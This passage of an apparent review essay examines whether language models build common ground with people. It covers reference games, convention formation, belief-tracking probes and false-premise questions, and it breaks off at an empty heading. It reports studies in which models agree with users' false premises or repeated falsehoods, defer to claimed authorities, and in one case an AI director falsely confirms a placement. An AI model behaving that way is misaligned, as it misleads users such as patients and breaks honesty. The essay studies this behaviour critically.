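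People directed by the AI did worst as the rounds went on. In one pair, the matcher asked about the band around a basket in the first two rounds and placed the basket correctly both times. In the third round, the AI mistakenly described a basket with a cat's head instead of the one with the band. In the fourth, it described a basket the matcher had placed earlier. The matcher wrote "that was already placed", and the AI answered "Got it" and told the matcher that the placement was correct. Matchers with an AI director rated the improvement in their collaboration 2.1 out of 5, while those with a human director rated it 4.9.

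### Repeated words and agreed names

Partners who have agreed on a name should repeat some of each other's words. Zeng and colleagues measured this for each basket by comparing the description in one round with the description in the round before:

overlap = content words that appear in both descriptions / content words in the later description

Suppose a director first writes "round wicker basket, dark arched handle", which has six content words. If the next description is "dark handle", both of its words come from the first one, so the overlap is 2/2, or 1. Repeating all six words also gives an overlap of 1, but the description is no shorter. Zeng and colleagues therefore consider overlap together with length. Their AI pairs had an overlap of at least 60%, compared with over 50% for human pairs, but kept using 35 or more content words per basket.

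High overlap may not even depend on the earlier conversation. A model that describes the same picture twice will probably choose similar words each time, whether or not it uses what it wrote before. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested this with GPT-5 in a game with coloured tangram pieces. They took rounds from different pairs who had described the same piece at about the same stage, and combined them into artificial pairs with no shared history. Among people, about a fifth of the turns in real pairs contained wording that the partners shared, but turns in the artificial pairs rarely did. Among AI players, 98% of turns contained shared wording in both the real and the artificial pairs.

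This is strong evidence that an AI pair can share a great deal of wording without an agreed name, but weaker evidence that these pairs had no agreed names. GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's, and almost any two messages that long will share some wording, so the measure was close to its maximum with or without a shared history. The change in length is more informative. By late in the session, people used about 30% as many content words as at the start, and GPT-5 used about 90%. People settled on names like "the batman", while GPT-5 wrote things like "three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch".

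Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) also warn in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* that a model can repeat a person's wording without any common ground. They propose checking whether partners coordinate their actions in a joint puzzle. That is a better test, but Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* that success in a task can also mislead.

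In Imai and colleagues' game, each player has three pictures and must work out which of them the partner also has. Pairs of GPT-4.1 scored an average of 15.0 out of 18, compared with 16.6 for people, and used more than twice as many words as people did. But the AI players tended to copy each other's guesses, which helps only when the correct answers are the same for both players, as they were in 56 of 150 rounds. GPT-4.1 scored 1.1 points more (out of 6) in those rounds than in the others, while people scored less than 0.1 more. When Imai and colleagues told the model not to reveal its guesses, the difference fell to 0.26. So part of GPT-4.1's score came from players agreeing without understanding each other's pictures.

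### How much the basket results can support

Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 "showed no hint of any ability to build common ground". That is more than their results can support. In the main experiment they turned off the model's reasoning, the working-out that it can do before it replies, so that it would answer quickly. (The prompt still required it to write a short plan before each message.) They then ran a few AI pairs with reasoning turned on, using one or two games for each setting:

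| Reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None (main experiment)** | 92% | 90% | 84% | 77% |
| **Low** | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| **Medium** | 92% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| **High** | 92% | 92% | 83% | 100% |

Accuracy no longer declined steadily. Zeng and colleagues point out that it did not steadily improve either, and take this as a lack of evidence for common ground. But one misplaced basket lowers a pair's accuracy in a single game by about eight percentage points, and a pair that starts with eleven or twelve baskets right has hardly any room to improve. These games are too few to show that reasoning solves the problem, but they make it risky to assume that the fall from 92% to 77% is true of GPT-5.2 in general.

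With high reasoning, the descriptions also shrank from 663 content words in the first round to 327 in the fourth. They were still long, and the total number of words exchanged fell by less than a tenth. Even so, the director shortened its descriptions and the pair ended with every basket in the right place, which at least hints at the ability that Zeng and colleagues did not find.

Their accuracy scores also combine failure to agree on names with losing track of position, which is a serious but separate fault in a collaborator. After the first round, AI directors sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which leads to a low score even if both partners have a good name for every basket.

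The prompt may have worsened the AI's performance. In each round, the AI's instructions included the line "Previous round feedback shows DIFFERENT baskets", although the baskets were the same twelve in a new order. Another line did explain that the order was new, but a director that took the first line literally would have had little reason to reuse an old name. The instructions also asked the AI director to encourage confirmations, which may explain some of the excessive checking. In one follow-up, Zeng and colleagues removed the rules about communication and the written plan, and accuracy still fell from 100% to 75%. They do not mention removing the line about different baskets.

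The verbosity is harder to explain away, since AI pairs wrote about 900 words or more per round in every version. Pairing different models did not help. In games between GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the most verbose partnership, accuracy in a round ranged from 8% to 63%. But verbosity is an unreliable sign that a model lacks common ground. People shorten their descriptions to save both partners effort, whereas a model has no such reason to be brief unless someone trains or tells it to. It may be able to use an agreed name and still write out the whole description, which a human partner then has to read.

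### AI pairs learn, but mixed pairs struggle

The clearest evidence that a model can use a shared history comes from Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*. They used GPT-5 with low reasoning. Each of ten tangrams came up once in each of five blocks, and partners took turns as director. The matcher could not ask questions, but after each choice both players saw the correct figure.

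| | Accuracy in the first block | Later accuracy | Average description |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human pairs** | 81% | 93% | 20 words, falling to 6 |
| **AI pairs** | 56% | 99% | 58 words, falling to 56 |
| **Mixed pairs** | 54% | About 70% | About 30 words by the end |

The AI pairs' first descriptions often failed, so their later success must have depended partly on what happened in earlier rounds. They also reused each other's words about twice as much as human pairs did. But they may not have formed pacts specific to each pair. Each copy of GPT-5 may have learned only how GPT-5 describes each figure, which would work equally well with any other copy. Swapping partners between two experienced pairs halfway through the game would help to show whether the pacts were specific to each pair.

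Mixed pairs improved much less, despite having the same feedback. One difference between the human and AI players was their use of analogies, such as "the ice skater", which made up 68% of descriptions in human pairs and 5% in AI pairs. Most of the other descriptions in AI pairs referred to geometric shapes. When GPT-5 directed a person, its next description of a figure was no closer to the previous one after a success than after a failure. In the other combinations, directors were more likely to keep their wording after a success.

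Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its messages short and shorten them further as the game went on. With this prompt, AI pairs became concise as well as accurate, so GPT-5 can produce short, stable names. Mixed pairs now exchanged messages about as short as those of human pairs and became slightly more accurate, but they were still much less accurate than human pairs. Message length was therefore not their main problem. Jones and colleagues suspect that people and models interpret the figures differently. If so, a person and GPT-5 might apply "leaping dancer" to different figures, and shorter messages would not fix that.

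Fifty-nine per cent of the people who played with this version of GPT-5 thought their partner was human. They had little sign that the partner might not see what they saw, and someone in that position can easily think a name has been agreed on when it hasn't.

Pairs of other AI models have done less well. According to *TRACE* (2026), Zhao and Conwell tested pairs of five models in 2025, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on a similar task. Human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, but the AI pairs showed no comparable improvement. The success that Jones and colleagues found may depend on the model, its reasoning or the feedback after every choice. None of these experiments includes a model newer than GPT-5.2, so they don't show how the stronger models released since then would do.

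### Understanding a short name and using one

A model might understand agreed names without producing them. In 2024 Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi had models play a simpler game with four pictures at a time. The models could often follow descriptions that grew shorter, some nearly as well as people, but they did not make their own descriptions more efficient when they were the speakers.

Models have more trouble following names that two other people have agreed on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025, *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*) gave seven models the transcripts of ten human pairs who had matched pictures of baskets and dogs. The human matchers had placed every card correctly. The three strongest models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) placed between 46% and 77% of the cards correctly, depending on the model and the round. None of the seven improved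 consistently as it read more rounds by the same pair.

The matchers could ask questions, so these models should also be compared with people who could only listen. Michael Schober and Herbert Clark tested such listeners on a similar task in 1989. Those who listened from the start got about 80% right in the first round and 90% by the fourth, while those who began in the third round got only 68–73%. The best models came close to these latecomers, although the models could reread every word. But the models' results also varied with the order in which the pictures appeared, which suggests that some of the difficulty lay in matching words to pictures rather than in following the agreed names.

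### Training models to shorten

*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) tests models with a game that uses words instead of pictures. The speaker must get a listener to pick one of four everyday objects without naming it, for example by describing a dustpan as something you sweep into. Each object comes up six times. Models not post-trained for convention formation, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often used longer descriptions as the game went on and kept introducing new words.

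Hua and colleagues then trained two small open models, Gemma and Llama, on television scripts, in which characters often shorten a description after its first use. Each training example paired a stretch of dialogue with two possible continuations, one using the longer description and the other using the shorter phrase that later replaced it in the script. Training favoured the longer description when a character first mentioned something and the shorter phrase when the character mentioned it again. Without the first-mention examples, a model might learn to use short names before anyone else could know what they meant. The models also learned to put a special marker before each repeated mention.

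In the game, which the models had not been trained on, Gemma's messages shrank by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama's by 14%, from 48 to 42. The listener, a version of GPT-4o, also became more accurate. People got down to 17 characters, but Hua and colleagues excluded about a third of the participants from that figure because they kept changing their wording and had apparently misread the instructions. The training hardly affected the models' scores on a test of general ability. In a 2025 study summarised by Jones and colleagues, Vaduguru and colleagues instead rewarded models both for being understood and for keeping messages short, and the models then developed short names with human listeners.

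Hua and colleagues' models learned that later mentions are usually shorter than the first. In conversation, the other person also has to accept the shorter name, and people return to a longer description when their partner looks confused. Hua and colleagues leave that ability to future work. Without it, a model could start writing "the Friday clause" to Ana because it has mentioned the clause before, even if she never adopted the phrase and can't tell which of two clauses it refers to.

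## Tests of whether models know what others know

Suppose Ana asks an assistant that can read the office email to write Ben a note about the contract. As before, the lawyer has emailed the correction to each of them separately, so Ben can't tell whether Ana has it. A good note would say "Thursday's corrected draft", because "the draft" could leave him guessing. To write it reliably, a model needs three abilities:

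- **Representing another's belief.** The model keeps track of what Ben knows or thinks, even where he is wrong.
- **Representing that a belief is shared.** The model keeps track of whether Ana and Ben each know that the other has the correction.
- **Acting on this.** The model chooses words that fit what Ben knows and what he can assume about Ana.

Older tests mostly ask about beliefs. In FANToM, a benchmark from 2023, characters leave a conversation and come back, and the model has to say what they believe about the part they missed. Some questions concern what one character thinks another believes. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) describes these questions as a choice between two answers, so guessing would get 50% right. Scores have since risen a lot. *XToM* (2025) reports that on short conversations in a multilingual version, GPT-3.5 scored 33–52% and GPT-4o scored 83–94%, depending on the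 language. In *OSCToM* (2026), even a specially trained model with only eight billion parameters reached 76% on FANToM. But a question about a character's beliefs also signals that those beliefs matter, whereas Ana's request for a note includes no such signal.

### Two players who have read the same stories

In the basket experiments, partners had to build common ground themselves. Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, gave some players common ground in advance and tested whether they would notice. Their game follows the rules of the board game *Dixit*. Each player holds cards with dreamlike pictures. One player, the storyteller, secretly picks a card and gives a clue to it. The others each add a card that fits the clue, and then vote on which card was the storyteller's.

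The storyteller scores three points if some but not all of the other players guess correctly, and nothing otherwise, so a good clue is clear to only some of them. Without shared background, models usually made their clues too easy. Depending on the model, 52% to 76% of clues were understood by everyone. GPT-5, for example, gave the clue "Too many heads of department" for a picture of a many-headed dragon.

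Ahuja and colleagues then put the same ten short stories into the instructions of two copies of a model. The instructions named each copy's partner, said that the partner also loved these stories, and suggested alluding to them in clues. The two opponents, both copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not get the stories. With this help, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 30–50% fewer obvious clues. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro hinted at a picture of a turkey by mentioning a story with a Thanksgiving dinner.

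To check that the partner benefited more than the opponents, Ahuja and colleagues calculated, for each of the two partners:

lift = share of clues the partner guesses − average share the other players guess

If a partner guesses eight clues out of ten and the opponents average five, the lift is 0.3. The average lift in both directions measures how exclusively the pair communicate. This average stayed fairly low even for the better models, and their scores as storytellers were about half the maximum. Many clues mentioned a story but also described the picture so plainly that players could guess it without having read the story.

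In another version, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both had the stories, but in half the conditions neither was told that the other had them too. They could remember the last three rounds, so they had some chance of finding out.

| | Instructions mention the partner | Storytelling score | Clues that used a story | Signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | Yes | 5.4 | 96% | 96% |
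| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | No | 6.0 | 83% | 5% |
| **GPT-5** | Yes | 4.8 | 93% | 91% |
| **GPT-5** | No | 1.2 | 20% | 10% |

Gemini did slightly better without the information, although it showed almost no awareness that GPT-5 knew the stories. It seems to have used them because they were in its input, and GPT-5 happened to understand. Keysar warned of such coincidences in experiments on people. GPT-5 mostly stopped using the stories when it had no assurance that anyone else knew them. This lowered its score, but it is closer to how someone who cares about common ground would behave.

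Neither model showed much sign of working out that they shared the stories, though the game provided evidence of this when one player alluded to a story and the other picked the right card. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the models had reason to believe, in Lewis's sense, that they shared the stories, but did not form that belief.

That is plausible, but the test was hard. The instructions that left out the partner also warned that the stories were "relatively niche" and that the other players might not know them. The version that named the partner supplied the fact and also recommended the tactic, so it doesn't show that a model would think of the tactic on its own. The "awareness" measure relied on the models' written reasoning, which may omit things, and OpenAI provides only a summary of GPT-5's. No people played, so nobody knows how quickly a person would have caught on. The version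 with a named partner mainly tests whether a model can act on shared background, while the other tests whether it represents that background as shared.

### A puzzle in which each person sees one side

Common ground between other people may be easier for a model to follow, since it can read everything they say to each other. In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026) recorded groups of four building a small structure from large Lego blocks. Three directors each had a picture of a different side of the target but didn't know which side it was. Only the fourth person, the builder, could touch the blocks. The directors had to combine what they knew by talking and pointing.

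Annotators turned each relevant remark, gesture and move into a statement such as "the blue block is next to the green block". They also marked whether each participant accepted, doubted or rejected it. A program then worked out the common ground with rules based on three assumptions: people believe what they see, their actions reveal what they intend, and their words reveal what they believe. Suppose the group is discussing whether a green block belongs on a red one:

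| Event | Participants who accept it | Entry in the common ground |
|---|---|---|
| Director 1 proposes it | Director 1 | None |
| The builder agrees and places the block | Director 1, builder | Shared by these two |
| Director 2 nods | Directors 1 and 2, builder | Shared by these three |
| Director 2 has second thoughts | Director 1, builder | Shared by these two again |
| Director 3 says it is wrong | No longer counted | Deleted |

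A doubt temporarily removes only the doubter from an entry, while a rejection deletes the entry. The rules are easy to inspect, and they allow two people to share common ground that a third person lacks. However, they add an entry whenever two people accept the same statement, without checking that either has noticed the other's agreement. This is usually harmless at a table where everyone can see and hear, but the rules would wrongly give Ana and Ben common ground about the correction after their two separate emails.

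Zhu and colleagues compared the program with three language models, which read the annotations as text. They measured the overlap between two sets of statements with the Dice coefficient:

overlap = 2 × statements in both sets / (statements in the first set + statements in the second)

The result is 0 if the sets have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. These are the averages for nine groups at the end of the task:

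| | Overlap with the real structure | Overlap with the rules' common ground |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules** | 0.37 | Not applicable |
| **Llama 3.2 (3B)** | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| **Qwen3 (4B)** | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| **GPT-5-mini, or GPT-5 where it left out answers** | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The rules described the finished structure somewhat better than GPT-5-mini, though the difference was not statistically significant. Two much smaller models did better than the rules. The last column bears more directly on common ground, and Zhu and colleagues take its low figures to mean that models struggle to identify what a group shares. The figures can't establish that, because the models were scored against the program's output, which matched the real structure only modestly, so either could be wrong where they disagree. It would be fairer to stop the participants now and then, ask each of them what the group had agreed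 on, and score the models against their answers.

A tenth group took almost an hour and never built the right structure. Qwen and GPT-5-mini matched the rules perfectly for this group, because its members were so confused that there was little or no common ground to find. It is encouraging that the models didn't invent any, but a model that always answered "nothing" would also have scored well.

The puzzle tests whether a model can represent that beliefs are shared, as an onlooker that doesn't have to act. Having the model write down the common ground as it goes may help. Mohapatra, Romary and colleagues (2026), in *Using Machine Mental Imagery for Representing Common Ground in Situated Dialogue*, built a system that follows two people describing rooms to each other. It records what each person has established in separate, simple sketches and outlines in blue anything merely assumed. Models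 answered questions about the conversation better from such records than from the full transcript, and did best with sketches and written summaries together.

### How a model stores a character's belief

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers alone whether it tracks beliefs or has found a shortcut, so some examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. One common tool is a probe, a small program trained to predict something from those numbers. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Wentao Zhu and colleagues showed in 2024 that probes on two small models could identify both what a character believed and what was true. Changing the activations along the directions the probes had found also changed the models' answers.

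Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how Llama-3-70B answers questions about characters' beliefs in very simple stories. In one story, Bob fills one container with beer, and Carla fills another with coffee. The model labels each character, container and drink by whether it came first or second. It stores the labels of the character and the container alongside the drink. When a question asks what Carla thinks her container holds, the model uses her label and the container's to find the position of the right drink, then retrieves the word.

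Prakash and colleagues tested this by copying activations from one story, whose answer was "tea", into the model as it was about to answer "coffee" for a second story. Copying them from late layers changed the answer to "tea", but copying them from certain middle layers changed it to "beer". Beer was the first drink mentioned in the second story, as tea was in the first, so the middle-layer activations held the drink's position and not yet the word. When a story states that Bob can see what Carla does, the model also looks up her action and adds it to what Bob knows.

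This is good evidence that a model can represent another's belief by a systematic method, at least in stories this simple, though the experiments used only stories that the model had answered correctly. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) had models read that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is red. The part of the activations that holds a colour doesn't indicate whether it is what Anna believes or the truth. A separate part, active at the point of the question, selects which colour to report.

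Common ground requires at least one more layer of belief, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Steele and colleagues have only preliminary results on these nested beliefs. Prakash and colleagues ask what Bob believes is in a container, but not whether Carla realises that he saw her fill it. Studies of models' internals therefore give much stronger evidence that models represent a person's belief than that they represent two people sharing it.

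### What a model infers about its user

Users don't usually say what they believe, but a model might infer something about them from how they write. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained probes to read users' demographic traits from Llama 2's activations. Similar probes in *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reached 100% accuracy. However, both papers used conversations written for the experiments. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on messages with explicit cues about the user. These probes scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar messages but only 0.39–0.43 on natural conversations.

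Holmov and colleagues had a model read a conversation and answer multiple-choice questions about the user's education, intentions and other traits, 13 in all. They then compressed the model's activations into 128 numbers and inserted these into a second copy that had not seen the conversation, adjusting the compression until the second copy gave much the same answers as the first. Probes trained on the compressed numbers scored 0.66–0.68 on natural conversations.

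Many probes may succeed because the user's words give away the answer. Someone who mentions their husband and their pension provides clues to their gender and age, which a program that sees only the text can use. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little unless we know how well the text alone predicts the answer. For users' demographics, the text did about as well as the model's activations. High scores on such traits therefore neither establish nor rule out that the model has its own estimate of the user.

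Changing a model's estimate of the user is a better test. When Holmov and colleagues edited the 128 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B to suggest a different trait, 78% of its answers about that trait changed as intended, compared with 13% after a random edit. Changing the inferred intention also changed whether models refused the same harmful request. So the models act on some estimate of the user, but it doesn't cleanly separate one trait from another, since the edits to Llama also changed 37% of its answers about other traits.

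An estimate of this kind helps establish common ground only indirectly. The model can guess from Ana's profession which technical terms she knows, but not whether she has read Thursday's draft. She also can't see the estimate, so she can't correct it or rely on it.

### Correct answers, wrong behaviour

A model can represent something about another person and still write as if it didn't. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages from people sharing something they had made, such as a birdhouse, where some wanted only recognition and others wanted criticism. Probes could tell the two apart in all six models tested, even with new wording. Yet three of the models often offered feedback to people who wanted only recognition. Replies from the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B, matched that wish 65% of the time, and 98% of the time after Kwon strengthened the corresponding signal in its activations.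 The models were small, and the study covers what people want, which is not quite the same as what they believe.

In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) found a similar gap for knowledge in tests that included some of the newest models. In one scene, a game character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A companion asks the character what the mechanics said. The model playing the character understands Spanish but has to answer as someone who doesn't.

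Each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. Zhang scored the replies by

net use = share that mention the scene's own hidden fact − share that mention the twin's,

which cancels out lucky guesses. Across 11 open-weight models, net use was 67 percentage points when the character couldn't understand the speech and 72 when the character couldn't hear it. Ten of the 11 had correctly answered, in at least 87% of scenes, that the character couldn't understand. One reply even combined the two: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

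Most of the proprietary models did far better. Net use was at most one point for GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, and at most about five for Claude Opus 5.5. All of them still passed on nearly everything the character was entitled to know. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points in the scenes with a foreign language, but only 3 when it reasoned for longer. So earlier models' failures to act on what another person knows are a poor guide to how the best current models behave. Some of this success is fragile, though. In another set of scenes, changing the input's layout and wording raised net use from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from almost 0 to 13 for Sonnet.

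Zhang's scenes test whether a model can represent what another can know and act on it, but not whether it can discover that something is shared, because the input includes what the character can hear and which languages the character speaks. Game developers can avoid the leak by giving the model only what its character could observe. Ana's assistant can't work that way, because it needs to see both of the lawyer's emails to realise that Ben doesn't know about hers.

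## Questions that take something false for granted

Enalapril, a drug for high blood pressure, gives some patients a cough. In a test case that HLTH (2026) describes, a patient blames the drug for a cough that began before the first pill. Suppose she asks a chatbot, "What can I do about the cough from my enalapril?" She doesn't assert that the drug causes her cough. She presupposes it, as Alice presupposed that she had a sister, and asks about something else. The chatbot can answer her, correct her or ask a question of its own:

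| Reply | What she can conclude | What happens to the premise |
|---|---|---|
| "Your doctor could switch you to another drug." | The chatbot also blames the enalapril | It enters the common ground |
| "It can't be the enalapril if you were coughing before you took any." | The chatbot rejects her explanation | It stays out, and both sides know why |
| "Did the cough start before or after your first pill?" | The chatbot hasn't settled on a cause | It stays open until she replies |

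The direct answer accommodates the premise. In Clark's terms, a relevant reply is evidence of understanding. Here it also looks like evidence of agreement, because someone who knew the premise was false would normally have said so. The answer therefore seems to give her guess independent support, and she may give up a drug that suits her while the real cause goes untreated.

If the chatbot also treats enalapril as the cause in the rest of what it writes, their common ground contains a falsehood. But if it would have rejected the claim when asked directly, she is treating as agreed something it has not accepted, which is false common ground. She can't tell from the reply which of the two has happened.

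### How often models correct the premise

Older test sets such as CREPE (2023) collected questions with false presuppositions from Reddit. In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied cancer patients' questions. They first asked three cancer doctors to rate answers to 25 questions from a support website. The doctors gave GPT-4-Turbo an average of 4.13 out of 5 and the site's social workers 3.20, but they noticed that models often answered without correcting a patient's misconception. In one example, companions had told a 70-year-old woman that nobody would treat her lymphoma because it was advanced. When her child asked what to expect, the model described palliative care but didn't mention that some advanced lymphomas are curable.

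Zhu and colleagues then collected 994 myths about cancer and had models write patients' questions that took them for granted. They kept the questions that a model had answered without correcting the myth, and doctors approved 585 of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro fully corrected 27.2% of the false premises, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 19.8% and GPT-4o 5.8%. GPT-4-Turbo, whose answers the doctors had liked best, corrected 15.4%, so a model can give good medical answers and still leave misconceptions uncorrected. In a later version of the paper, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did better, but none corrected more than 43%.

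These figures probably overstate how often models fail with ordinary patients, since at least one model had already failed on each question. Some of the premises are also debatable. One person asks how often a brother with melanoma should see a dermatologist for a full-body check. The expected correction is that melanoma can also develop where dermatologists don't usually look, such as in the eyes. That is useful to know, but the question doesn't presuppose otherwise, and a plain answer would add nothing false to the common ground.

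Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested models on a broader set of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They worded each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence in its favour. The models, which included GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims even when they reasoned before replying. With the strongest wording, the failure rate rose to 37–70%. But the stronger wordings change the task, and a model may write a one-sided article because the user demanded one, as it would write a speech for one side of a debate.

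### The same falsehood fifty times

A user may keep insisting on a false claim after the model corrects it. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona published a study of this in *Scientific Reports* in September 2026. They wrote 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", and repeated each one up to 50 times in a single chat. They tested seven models that were old by then: DeepSeek-R1, Meta's Llama 3 70B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini).

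According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will agree and misinform*, GPT-3.5 affirmed the false statement in 12.3% of its replies and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08%. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first but agreed with 18 after fifty repetitions. The Financial Express adds that in 34 of GPT-3.5's 100 chats, the model rejected a statement, accepted it and then rejected it again. When one person keeps repeating a claim and another keeps rejecting it, both know it is in dispute. But when a model wavers, the user can't tell from its latest reply whether it will treat the claim as true in the next one.

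DeepSeek-R1 affirmed the statement 1% of the time when the user repeated it and 22.2% of the time when the user argued for it, although some of its replies were sarcastic and hard to classify. GPT-3.5's rate fell to 2.6% when the user argued, according to Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT a další chatboty mají znepokojivou slabinu*, a Czech report on the study.

In new chats, the researchers also showed the models their own wrong replies. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected every one. They could evidently recognise the falsehoods, so something in the original conversations must have led them to agree.

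### Ignorance, oversight or deference

A model that recommends a remedy for the "enalapril cough" may lack the relevant fact. It may have the fact but fail to notice that the question depends on it. Or it may register the problem and go along with the patient anyway, which is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. A single bad answer fits all three explanations, but experiments can separate them:

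| Explanation | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| **Not knowing the fact** | Ask the model to judge the claim, mixed in with true ones | It gets the claim wrong even then |
| **Not noticing the presupposition** | Tell the model to check for false assumptions | It corrects more false premises without objecting to sound ones |
| **Deferring to the user** | Keep the claim the same but change who endorses it | It accepts the claim more often when the user does |

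Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, came close to ruling out ignorance as the reason models accept false premises. They had five models each write two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 popular films. Each model then judged its own statements without the labels and got at least 91% right, excluding those where it said it didn't know. Finally, a user mentioned the scenes from the false statements as personal favourites. DeepSeek's model went along with 64.6% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash with 58.7%, GPT-5 with 13.3%, Grok 4 with 11.2% and Claude Opus 4 with very few. DeepSeek's model praised a nonexistent "gut-wrenching" scene from *The Shawshank Redemption* in which guards catch the prisoner Red hiding in a laundry truck.

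The models had already rejected most of the false scenes they accepted, when they were asked to judge them. Dutta and colleagues concede having no independent record of what happens in each film, so a model may sometimes have been wrong to reject a scene and right to accept it later. That could account for some cases, but hardly for more than half of them.

Ignorance probably matters more in another of their tests, in which the user asks, "what about the scene with the Hitler reference?" GPT-5 said there was such a scene in 46% of the films, though only about 12% of them mention Hitler. A model that can summarize a film's plot may not be able to recall every line of its dialogue, and the word "the" implies that the scene exists.

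Models may also overlook a false premise because nobody has asked them to check for one. Even small models can often work out what a sentence presupposes when asked. In *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on sentences like "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife". The models mostly agreed with people about what such sentences take for granted, though they seemed to rely on superficial patterns. When Zhu and colleagues added a carefully tuned warning to the prompt, models corrected up to 80% of the false premises about cancer, which suggests that many of their earlier failures were oversights. But the warned models also found false premises in 41% of a further 150 questions that contained none, so some of the gain came from objecting more often whether or not a premise was false.

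*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that deference is a cause in its own right. Kumar and Chopra added the same wrong answer to trivia questions, attributing it either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. Attributing it to a source overturned 45–88% of previously correct answers in seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The user's claim usually had less effect. The eighth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, resisted both.

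Kumar and Chopra then looked inside the open models for the pattern of activations that went with each kind of endorsement, and removed it. These are the results for Qwen3.5, in percentage points:

| Pattern removed | Change in agreement with a wrong source | Change in agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|
| **Source** | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| **User** | −10.8 | −41.6 |

Two other models gave similar results. The models' trust in users therefore seems partly separate from their trust in sources, and a developer who trains a model to disagree with users may still leave it too trusting of sources. That matters when users pass on a premise from someone else, such as a leaflet or a pharmacist. However, Kumar and Chopra tested open endorsements, and a presupposition is easier to miss.

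The same reply can have more than one cause. Sathyanathan and colleagues read the reasoning behind 240 replies in which two open models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the reasoning expressed uncertainty, and most of those then introduced small factual errors that later steps built on. In 43% of the 240, the models presented evidence selectively or misrepresented it. Ignorance may explain the small errors, but leaving out contrary evidence looks more like sycophancy.

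### When the speaker takes it back

The patient may also correct herself: "Actually, I think I was coughing before I started the tablets." A model that tracks common ground should then stop attributing the cough to the enalapril, including in later advice.

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) studies a milder kind of withdrawal, in which a speaker takes back something they only implied. In its example, Bo asks Aya whether there is anything to help with. Aya says, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks," which implies that Bo could buy them. She then adds that Cai must have gotten around to it by now. Aya hasn't contradicted herself, because she never said that Cai still needed help, but Bo should now check before going to buy drinks.

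The test contains 271 such cases, some invented and others taken from recorded telephone conversations and newspaper articles. The model is given the conversation with and without the second remark and judges whether the implied statement is true. It passes if it rates the statement as more likely true than false before the withdrawal and lowers that probability, even slightly, after it.

People readily made these updates, but models did so less reliably, especially in natural conversation. The strongest models, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people at recognising some kinds of implied meaning, for example that "some" suggests "not all". But with remarks from real conversations, models had trouble doing better than chance. Qwen 3 32B did worse than people even when the speaker explicitly denied what the earlier remark had implied.

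In many cases, models also identified the implied statement without seeing the remark or its context, presumably because it was plausible anyway. A model that relies on plausibility will be slow to drop a very likely statement, such as "enalapril causes coughs", when the speaker withdraws it. But the study measures probabilities on true-or-false questions, so it doesn't show whether a model would keep acting on a withdrawn premise in later replies.

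### The case for letting premises pass

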